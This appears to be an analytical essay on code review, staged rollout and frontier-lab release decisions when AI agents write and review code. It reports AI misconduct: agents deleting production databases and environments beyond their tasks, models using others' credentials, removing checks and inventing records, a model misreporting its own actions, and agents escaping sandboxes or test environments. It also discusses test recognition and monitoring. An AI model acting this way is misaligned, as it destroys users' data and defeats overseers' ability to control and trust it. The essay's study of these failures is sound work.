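One startup is not enough to show how common this is, but the case suggests that a firm that strictly requires human approval may have less human review than its records imply. A firm like Vercel at least knows which changes no human reviewed.

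### What happened to reverts and incidents

Osmani, Lunt and Wang write that Anthropic's Claude Code team merged over twice as many pull requests in September 2026 as in June, and that the proportion it later reverted fell by over 40%. These results are encouraging, but they are the company's own figures. If merges had exactly doubled and the reverted proportion had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by 20%. The proportion would also fall if agents were adding many small, safe changes that people would never have bothered to make.

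A count of reverts includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. When an agent can write a repair in minutes, a team may prefer to fix a bad change instead of reverting it. The team was also improving its automated reviews and relying more on them during this period, so the figures can't show what would have happened if people had kept approving a larger share of the changes.

The changes RADAR handled were reverted about a third as often as other changes at Meta and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR approves only changes it classifies as low-risk, and those would presumably have failed less often whoever approved them. For a fair test, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the outcomes.

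A study by He and colleagues provides better evidence on the overall effect because it followed a whole company over time. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests and the company had reached its target. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug-fix pull request than a new-feature one in the week or two after merging an AI-authored change.

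This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about slow damage, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because reverts and quick follow-up fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The company also decides which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and those may be safer than average. The setting was also favourable, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases. He and colleagues found little gain in older code.

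Some evidence about incidents suggests the opposite. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring live systems, raised its merges from about 30 to 74 on its busiest weekdays. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. By that account, each change was about as risky as before, but customers still faced more incidents.

*Agentic Code Review*, an essay on Osmani's personal website, cites a worse result from Faros AI, a company that sells engineering analytics. Among 22,000 developers, incidents per pull request more than tripled (up 242.7%) as teams moved from low to high use of AI, and the median review took over five times as long. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, since a team can revert a constant share of its changes while the remaining faults cause more incidents. Teams that adopt AI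 heavily may also differ from other teams in other ways, such as taking on more ambitious products.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of removing a human approver. The evidence suggests that a firm can shift much of its code review to software without an immediate surge in reverts. But a firm that counts only reverts could easily miss a rise in incidents like the one Faros AI reports.

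### Who reviews agents' code in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their pull requests, so outsiders can study them without a company's permission. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology, covers 25,264 pull requests by agents from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and added code to it. One person handled nearly nine in ten, including those where that person reviewed the work but didn't change it, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*.

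Even among small teams with over 30 agent pull requests in the period, most still had a single reviewer. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests that one person handled and 80.3% of those that several people handled. These similar rates don't show that one reviewer is as good as several, because the study has no data on later reverts or bug fixes. Single reviewers also mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled fixes.

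All of the study's categories include at least one reviewer, so they don't show how often changes had none. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular repositories up to July 2025 and counts reviews more strictly. Only 24.2% of them received a formal review, and 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's. A developer who reads an agent's code and just merges it leaves no formal review, so people probably read more than 24.2% of the pull requests, but these records don't show how many more.

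Both studies' data ends in summer 2025, before most of the growth in agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has more recent evidence from open-source AI projects, where 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI by the end of the period. About 80% of the pull requests without such traces still received a formal review from someone other than the author, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

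The review rate fell most for pull requests from "fleet operators", evidently people who run many agents at once. It dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Even in early 2024, their pull requests were reviewed less often than other contributors', so agents explain at most part of the gap.

Human reviewers also wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines of changed code as in early 2024. Cleaner AI-written code can't fully explain the drop, because the rate also fell for pull requests without traces of AI, although some of those may contain AI-written code that the researchers could not detect. Reviewing agents may now deal with small problems before a person looks. Longer changes would also lower the rate, even if people wrote as many comments on each pull request. The drop is also consistent with reviewers being overloaded. Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to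 risk-based code review*, cites another study in which reviewers who saw more AI-authored pull requests left 22% fewer inline comments and approved a larger share.

Code review finds bugs and, as Osmani, Lunt and Wang recognise, also teaches people how the rest of the system works. Counting reverts would not measure the loss of that knowledge. According to @IT, nobody on the Claude Code team understands the whole product, and the team believes nobody needs to, because Claude can write an accurate explanation of any part in a few minutes. Such explanations work well for a planned change, but they might work less well if they contained the same misunderstanding as the code. This is one reason *Comprehension Audits* proposes checking directly how well people understand the work.

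### When Claude reviews Claude

All the reviewing agents in the Claude Code team's process are Claude, and Claude also writes most of the code. Paddo objects that copies of one model share blind spots, so their votes are not independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewing agent misses 30% of bugs. If five agents made their mistakes independently, all five would miss only about one bug in 400 (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). But if every copy misses the same 20% of bugs, adding copies can't bring the miss rate below 20%. Voting could even raise the miss rate, because verifiers meant to remove false alarms may discard a real bug that one agent notices but most copies fail to recognise.

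Some evidence suggests that models repeat their own mistakes. Paddo gave various models the same real programming tasks several times. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction in four runs at different effort settings, a mistake that Claude Sonnet never made in 80 runs. The tasks involved writing code rather than reviewing it, but a model that keeps making a mistake may well overlook it in review. Changing the model doesn't always help, since there was one task that no model from any lab completed.

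Paddo also has other labs' models review changes that Claude has already passed. In 29 of 51 such reviews between 20 September and 27 October, the other model found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out, and a second let one user read another's files.

Those 29 reviews are not independent, because they covered only about ten changes and 12 of the reviews were of a single large pull request. Developers had also changed some of the code between the two reviews, so Claude had never seen some of the bugs. Claude also decided which findings were real and rejected about a quarter of them, so the count depends partly on the model whose blind spots were in question. Paddo describes the results as a signal rather than a benchmark.

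A second review by Claude might also have found some of these bugs. In Anthropic's fifty-round case, the same reviewer kept finding old problems it had missed earlier, which looks more like incomplete searching than a permanent blind spot. More reviews by the same model can catch bugs missed through incomplete searching, but not those in a permanent blind spot.

Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had passed every check in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a real improvement. The figure leaves out the bugs that earlier checks did catch, so it doesn't measure the reviewer's overall success rate. An automated reviewer could catch a third of the bugs behind past incidents and still miss faults that an experienced engineer would have noticed immediately.

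Shared blind spots matter most for low-tier changes, because no person reviews those changes after the agents finish. Having another lab's model review them too would be a fairly cheap precaution, though someone or something would have to weed out its false alarms. To find out how much it helps, Anthropic could give past changes that Claude approved, but that have known faults, to both a fresh copy of Claude and another lab's model, and compare how many faults each finds.

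## Putting ordinary software and retrained models into production

Checks before a merge miss some faults, so the steps after it have to limit the damage. Honeycomb's incidents rose along with its merges, and it now tries to keep each incident easy to contain instead of trying to hold the number of incidents flat.

On the Claude Code team, merged code reaches users with little human involvement. An outline in @IT marks both the employee trial and the gradual public release as automated. People mostly watch for problems and roll back the changes that cause them. Anthropic's playbook recommends a stricter process for customers, in which a named release manager authorises every production rollout.

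### From merge to users at Claude Code

New behaviour in Claude Code usually goes out behind a feature flag, a switch that sets whether a running program uses the new code or the old. In the chat example, the server would hold both versions of the function that trims answers, and the flag would select one for each user. The new code could then be in production for days before any customer used it.

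A flag also makes a change easier to undo. The Claude Code team can switch off a flag without deploying anything. GitHub's *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021) describes the alternative of rolling back a whole deployment while users wait for a working service and other teams wait to deploy.

Switching off a flag restores the old behaviour but does not undo changes made to data while the flag was on. If the faulty chat function had saved shortened answers to users' histories, the last lines would still be missing. Flags can also interact, and ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams could test.

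According to *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic gives new features to its employees first and releases them to the public only if those employees keep using them. This is a sensible way to test whether a feature is useful, though people who work at an AI lab are not typical customers.

Public versions go to a "latest" channel first and to a "stable" channel later. People who choose the latest channel encounter new faults first, which gives the team time to fix them before the version reaches the stable channel. The delay helps only if somebody notices the faults in that time.

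The author of each change and an engineer on a weekly on-call rota watch dashboards of reverts and incidents. If something goes wrong, they can turn off the flag, revert the build or ship a repair. Incidents are later reviewed to determine which layer of checks should have caught the fault.

### Letting a metric start the rollback

The pre-approved rollback in Anthropic's playbook is the last of three graded responses. A script compares one metric, such as the rate of server errors, with a rolling average. At one standard deviation from the average, the script only logs the reading. At two, it calls Claude to investigate with read-only tools. Claude may start the rollback or open a pull request only at three. The script contains no AI model, so the same readings always produce the same response.

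Even a limit of three standard deviations produces false alarms. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about one in 740 will exceed the upper limit by chance, so a script that checks every minute would raise about two false alarms a day. Anthropic suggests adding rules from industrial quality control that use several readings together. One common rule triggers an alarm after eight readings in a row on the same side of the average, which can reveal a drift too small to reach the three-deviation limit.

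An unnecessary rollback usually does little harm, because it returns the service to a version that worked. That is probably why the playbook lets an agent start a rollback in production but not a rollout. Anthropic also wants the rollback to be a single command that the team rehearses regularly in staging, so that the team finds problems with it before an emergency.

### Faults that slipped past the metrics

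Three changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, and Anthropic took between four days and almost five weeks to reverse them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates.

| Change | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
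| Instruction to write shorter replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered Claude's reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In internal tests, its work was slightly worse but waits were much shorter. A dashboard of response times would have shown an improvement, but users complained and Anthropic reversed the change. A 30-day rolling average would not have helped detect the problem for long, because by the time of the reversal it would have covered only days after the change.

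The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by employees.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave its reviewing agent the pull requests that introduced the bug, along with the other repositories needed for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

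For the third change, Anthropic told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

Small drops are hard to detect. Suppose a model passes half its tasks and a change lowers that to 47%. If a team tests each version on 100 separate tasks, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. The team would need roughly 2,200 tasks per version before a three-point gap was twice its standard error. Complaints were also hard to interpret at first, because each change affected different users at different times and the reports looked like normal variation.

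Anthropic has since tightened its process. Every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) now goes through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release. More employees now use the exact public version of Claude Code. These measures add time and testing, but none requires another person's approval.

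### Models that retrain on a schedule

A live service can also change without anyone editing its code. A fraud-detection model learns from past payments and becomes less accurate as criminals change their methods, so its owner retrains it regularly on newer data. Models that rank search results or recommend films also go out of date. Because the design stays the same, a company can write the release test once and have software apply it to each new version. In Google's open-source toolkit TFX, one component checks a new model against set thresholds and another deploys it only if it passes.

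Suppose a payment company retrains its fraud model every night. The pipeline should first check the data for missing fields or sudden shifts, such as payments recorded in cents instead of dollars. It then trains a new model and compares it with the live one on recent payments that neither has seen. If the new model is accurate and fast enough, overall and in each country, it starts handling a small share of payments. The company keeps the old model ready in case the new one starts blocking far more customers.

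A rule that compares each retrained model only with the previous night's model can miss a gradual decline. If the rule allows AUC to fall by 0.001 each night, thirty such falls could add up to 0.03 without breaking it. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older model as well would reveal the decline.

Some errors appear only long after the trial ends. A cardholder may dispute a fraudulent payment weeks after it happened, so two days of live use can show that a model blocks too many payments but not how much fraud it misses. The model also affects its own future training data, because the company may never learn whether a blocked payment was legitimate. Recommendation models get faster feedback because a click takes seconds, but more clicks do not prove that people will still like the service in a year.

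At Trip.com, agents redesigned a ranking model, which is different from routine retraining. Wu and Hsieh report that the new model entered the company's standard release process. That process first requires enough improvement on stored data and then an A/B test, where the company shows the old version to some users and the new version to others and compares what they do. The new model also had to respond quickly enough, which was a concern because its longer input needed more computation.

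Wu and Hsieh consider a gain of 0.1 percentage points on stored data large enough to matter in production, because past gains of that size led to about 0.1% more bookings or other conversions. The agents contributed slightly less than that, and the human design had already passed the threshold without them.

The A/B test could not measure the effect of the agents' work separately, because it combined that work with many other changes. If one change raised bookings by 0.3% and another lowered them by 0.1%, the test would still show an overall gain. A combined test can protect customers from a release that is worse overall, but it can miss a single harmful change.

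### The production database deleted in nine seconds

Staged rollout only helps with changes that go through it. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent used by PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's production database without deploying any code.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

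To carry out the deletion, the agent searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the production volume had been deleted.

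The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored the newest copy it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

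When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its instructions against destructive commands. An agent's explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. But the instructions did exist, and they did not prevent the deletion.

Railway eventually recovered the data, and Crane confirmed this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that Railway had separate disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so PocketOS had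 to operate as if the data were gone.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting which projects a program can reach. A token for one production project might therefore still have let a program delete that project's storage, even if the token's owner only wanted to manage domains.

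Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. Another customer had discovered this before PocketOS. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee answers that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and announced the change in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

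Crane had asked for more, including confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That message would have helped if Crane had read it carefully. But testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that people often don't read such requests carefully. A delay gives people two days to notice a mistake, so they don't have to catch it beforehand. It doesn't help with actions that have immediate and lasting effects, such as sending customers' records to a stranger.

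A classifier might have blocked the request. PocketOS was using Cursor, but Claude Code's auto mode blocked production deployments and mass deletions of cloud storage by default as early as March, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Auto mode's classifier would have had good reason to object to a deletion that nobody had asked for. But it might not have known that the volume belonged to production, because the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, and the classifier does not read the results of tool calls, to protect it from malicious text in them.

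Two earlier failures also involved agents with direct access to live systems. @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由* describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a user's production database, destroying more than 1,200 records. The user, Jason Lemkin, had told it eleven times not to change anything. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent experimenting in development could not damage production data.

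The other failure happened at Amazon, where an engineer used the company's Kiro agent to fix a small bug in a tool that tracks cloud spending. The agent had an operator's permissions and deleted the environment to rebuild it, which took the tool offline for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions rather than the AI, and made peer review mandatory for access to production. Peer review relies on a second person noticing a problem, whereas Railway's and Replit's changes reduce the harm from a mistake even if nobody is paying attention.

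### More code, but not as many releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. If approval were the main constraint on releasing software, one would expect code to accumulate while awaiting it, and the gap is roughly consistent with that.

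Approval probably accounts for some of the gap, since the number of reviewers has not grown as fast as the number of pull requests. But merges can still increase greatly with human review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, merges per engineer doubled while people still reviewed most pull requests.

Clinton reports that Intercom, a customer-service software company, approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, and that its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. If reviewers' time had been the only constraint and they had kept approving the same number of changes, now 81% of the total, automatic approval would have raised output by about 23% (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). Something else, such as faster reviews or better tests, must have contributed most of the doubling.

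Other explanations could matter as much as approval. Some of the extra code, such as exploratory tools, was never meant for release. A team that publishes a new version every month can put twice as much work into each one without publishing more often. Somebody also has to decide what customers need, and faster coding does little to speed that up.

Firms could tell these explanations apart by recording how long finished changes wait for an approver and how long they wait for anything else. If most of the waiting happens after approval, removing the approver will not produce many more releases.

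### When a rollout can run unattended

A rollout can reasonably go ahead without human approval if harm would show quickly in a metric, only a few users get the change at first, and the team can restore the old version. All three conditions are necessary, because a small trial is little use if nobody can tell that it is going badly, and even with an excellent metric, a team can't restore a database that has no backup.

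| Change | Does harm show quickly? | Can exposure start small? | Can the old version come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat fix behind a flag | Yes, if someone counts missing lines | Yes | Yes, unless it damages stored data |
| Retrained fraud model | Too many blocked payments do; missed fraud may take weeks | Yes | Yes, though the old model goes out of date |
| Deletion of a production database | Yes | No | Only with a delay or a separate backup |
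| Release of a frontier model | Crashes and slow answers do; serious misuse may not | Yes, for a model on the lab's own servers | The old service can, but the effects of misuse may remain |

A frontier model release does not meet the first condition for the harms that labs worry about most. Metrics can quickly show that a model is slow or gives worse answers, but they may not show that someone is using it to prepare a cyberattack, because the requests can look like ordinary work and the damage may happen months later on somebody else's computers.

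Starting with a few users helps less with models than with ordinary software. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to do serious harm. A trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have only about a 1% chance of including such a person. The trial would almost certainly look safe, but a wider release to 50 million people would then reach about 50 people who would do serious harm.

Whether a release meets the third condition depends on how the lab offers the model. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can withdraw it and restore the previous one, but it cannot undo an attack or make users forget what they learned. If the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, people can keep using their copies after the lab withdraws the model.

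## How a frontier lab decides to release a model

Labs have to judge the worst harms a frontier model might cause before they release it, because a trial with a few users can't reveal them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do this under a safety framework that the lab wrote for itself. Staff collect evidence of what the model can do and how it behaves, reviewers criticise the evidence, and a few senior people decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit it to approved customers, or hold it back.

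### Who has the final say

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, decide whether to release a model. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and make any development or deployment decisions that depend on it. After deciding, they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

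Anthropic might argue that a risky model adds little danger because other labs' models already pose much the same risk. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer. The extra check makes sense because almost any lab could excuse almost any release by pointing to a competitor. The policy gives the board and the trust no veto over other releases, although a company's board can usually replace its chief executive.

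Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The chief executive or a delegate then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). In November, OpenAI still named the same two bodies, but in looser terms. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company's judgements "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. That sentence covers many smaller research decisions as well as releases, which could explain the wording, but an optional review still gives less protection than a required one.

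Who decides at Google DeepMind is less clear. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and a model that may be close to one needs a response plan. In the February 2025 version, the lab listed three councils that could approve such a plan: its own AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. One or more of them might approve a plan, and the framework named no individual. Google owns the lab and could presumably overrule it. The testing is better documented. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes automated safety tests alongside red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards.

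A government can also overrule a lab's decision to release a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The Trump administration then ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Tech Brew reports that Anthropic withdrew both models in response. Anthropic later restored access.

### The documents behind a decision

A system card describes one new model, or several versions of it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, covers two configurations of a single model. Anthropic's risk reports assess all the company's public models together, plus any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

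Anthropic used to write separate reports on what a model could do (the capability report) and whether the protections were good enough (the safeguards report). A risk report now covers both. Internal experts draft it, and other staff look for weaknesses before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted version, so the people who approve the report know that many colleagues could spot a misleading public version.

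Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months but releases new models whenever they are ready. A model released between two reports needs its own risk analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than the models it has already analysed. Otherwise, the company can rely on the earlier analysis and the new model's system card.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight claims that critics can challenge separately. One is that the models are unlikely to have the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. A third is that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned in some situations.

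The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well find errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

OpenAI draws on three main kinds of evidence about a model's alignment when making decisions about training and release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains the weaknesses of each. Fixed tests make it easy to compare models, but a model may detect that it is being tested. Records of real work are more natural, but they can miss rare failures and reflect whatever OpenAI's researchers happened to be doing. The third kind comes from auditing agents that search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.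 Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that the Preparedness Framework may go further than the law and may define catastrophic risk differently.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a lab promises more protection. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". It does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

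On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The rating did not prohibit a release, but OpenAI had to meet a higher standard of protection first.

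Anthropic has four main thresholds.

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls, constant testing for ways around them, and tighter security |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce world-class experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | At least the same protections, applied to more uses, and advice to policymakers on the likeliest routes |
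| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, given its access and autonomy | Publish its assessment of the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help double the pace of AI progress | Log all critical development work, use AI to look for problems in the logs, research stronger security, and get outside review |

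Earlier versions of the policy listed specific controls for each level. Anthropic found these lists too rigid and now puts more weight on whether a developer can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument.

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the old rate. If a normal year made AI development nine times as effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times as effective (9 × 9). According to thezvi, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was roughly twice the earlier rate, with wide uncertainty, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

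Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi also quotes, read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's review of the August report was more guarded. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold, and if it concludes that one has, any heavily redacted risk report that covers the model must go to an outside reviewer.

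### One model under two access rules

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for Mythos through a verification programme for security or biomedical work.

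The model's skill at finding security flaws is a good reason for the split. In a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Firefox's developers can use that skill to fix the browser, but a criminal could use it to break in. With a single rule for everyone, a lab would have to either deny the skill to the developers or offer it to the criminal.

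Classifiers on Fable block high-risk security tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. An older model answers these requests instead, Claude Opus 4.8 for security and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Business customers outside the security programme can still use Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic made part of the decision during training, when it deliberately limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising code for AI chips. If a model never acquires a skill, nobody can get that skill from it, even by stealing the weights, whereas an access rule only keeps the skill from most customers.

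Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low. In one of its own tests, Anthropic put the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

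That is a large improvement, but suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the new model's outputs than in those of any other recent Claude model, so some of the drop might come from the model recognising tests better. Anthropic accepts that this makes real behaviour harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

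However, models don't always behave better in tests they recognise than in real use. In a study that OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. A lab can therefore learn from a test that the model recognises, especially about which of two models is safer, but the exact percentage is less reliable.

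After release, Anthropic monitors use across many requests, because a harmful project may consist of steps that each look innocent. It keeps most customers' data for 30 days to do this. It can also adjust the safeguards. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. Fewer blocks are an improvement if the old classifiers stopped a lot of harmless work, but we can't tell from the number of blocks whether more harmful requests now get through.

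Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos model because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. New safeguards may have justified the change, but a restriction of this kind may give software makers only a few months to repair their products.

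### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, shortly before its annual developer conference, the company announced that it had shelved the release.

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the work a user had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions accurately. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond its task without checking back, and in some tests gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

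These two faults make each other worse when an agent works alone. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair one test and it also changes the database settings. The engineer can undo the extra change if the agent reports it, but if the summary mentions only the test, the engineer may approve the work and discover the change when something breaks. Reviewing results instead of each step works only if the agent reports honestly.

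Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", in which an AI stops before it has finished. This improvement probably contributed to the problem, because a model that tries harder to finish has more occasions to exceed a limit. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted scope.

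Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI planned to find out what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI cited the shelved model as an example of pacing its releases, and wrote that its new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour slow releases down.

The case is good evidence that an internal review can stop a commercially important release. OpenAI gave up a scheduled launch while its competitors were releasing models every few weeks. The model also failed because of how it behaved, not because it had crossed a capability threshold, so the company was assessing more than dangerous skills.

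It is weaker evidence that the review would catch a subtler problem. A decline from one model to the next is fairly easy to notice when both take the same tests. But a new model that was as deceptive as the last would show no decline, and one that had learned to behave well only in tests might show an improvement.

### Approval before internal use and training

The review of GPT-6.1 Astra came near the end of its development, but a model can do harm well before that. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule covering only public release could not have prevented this.

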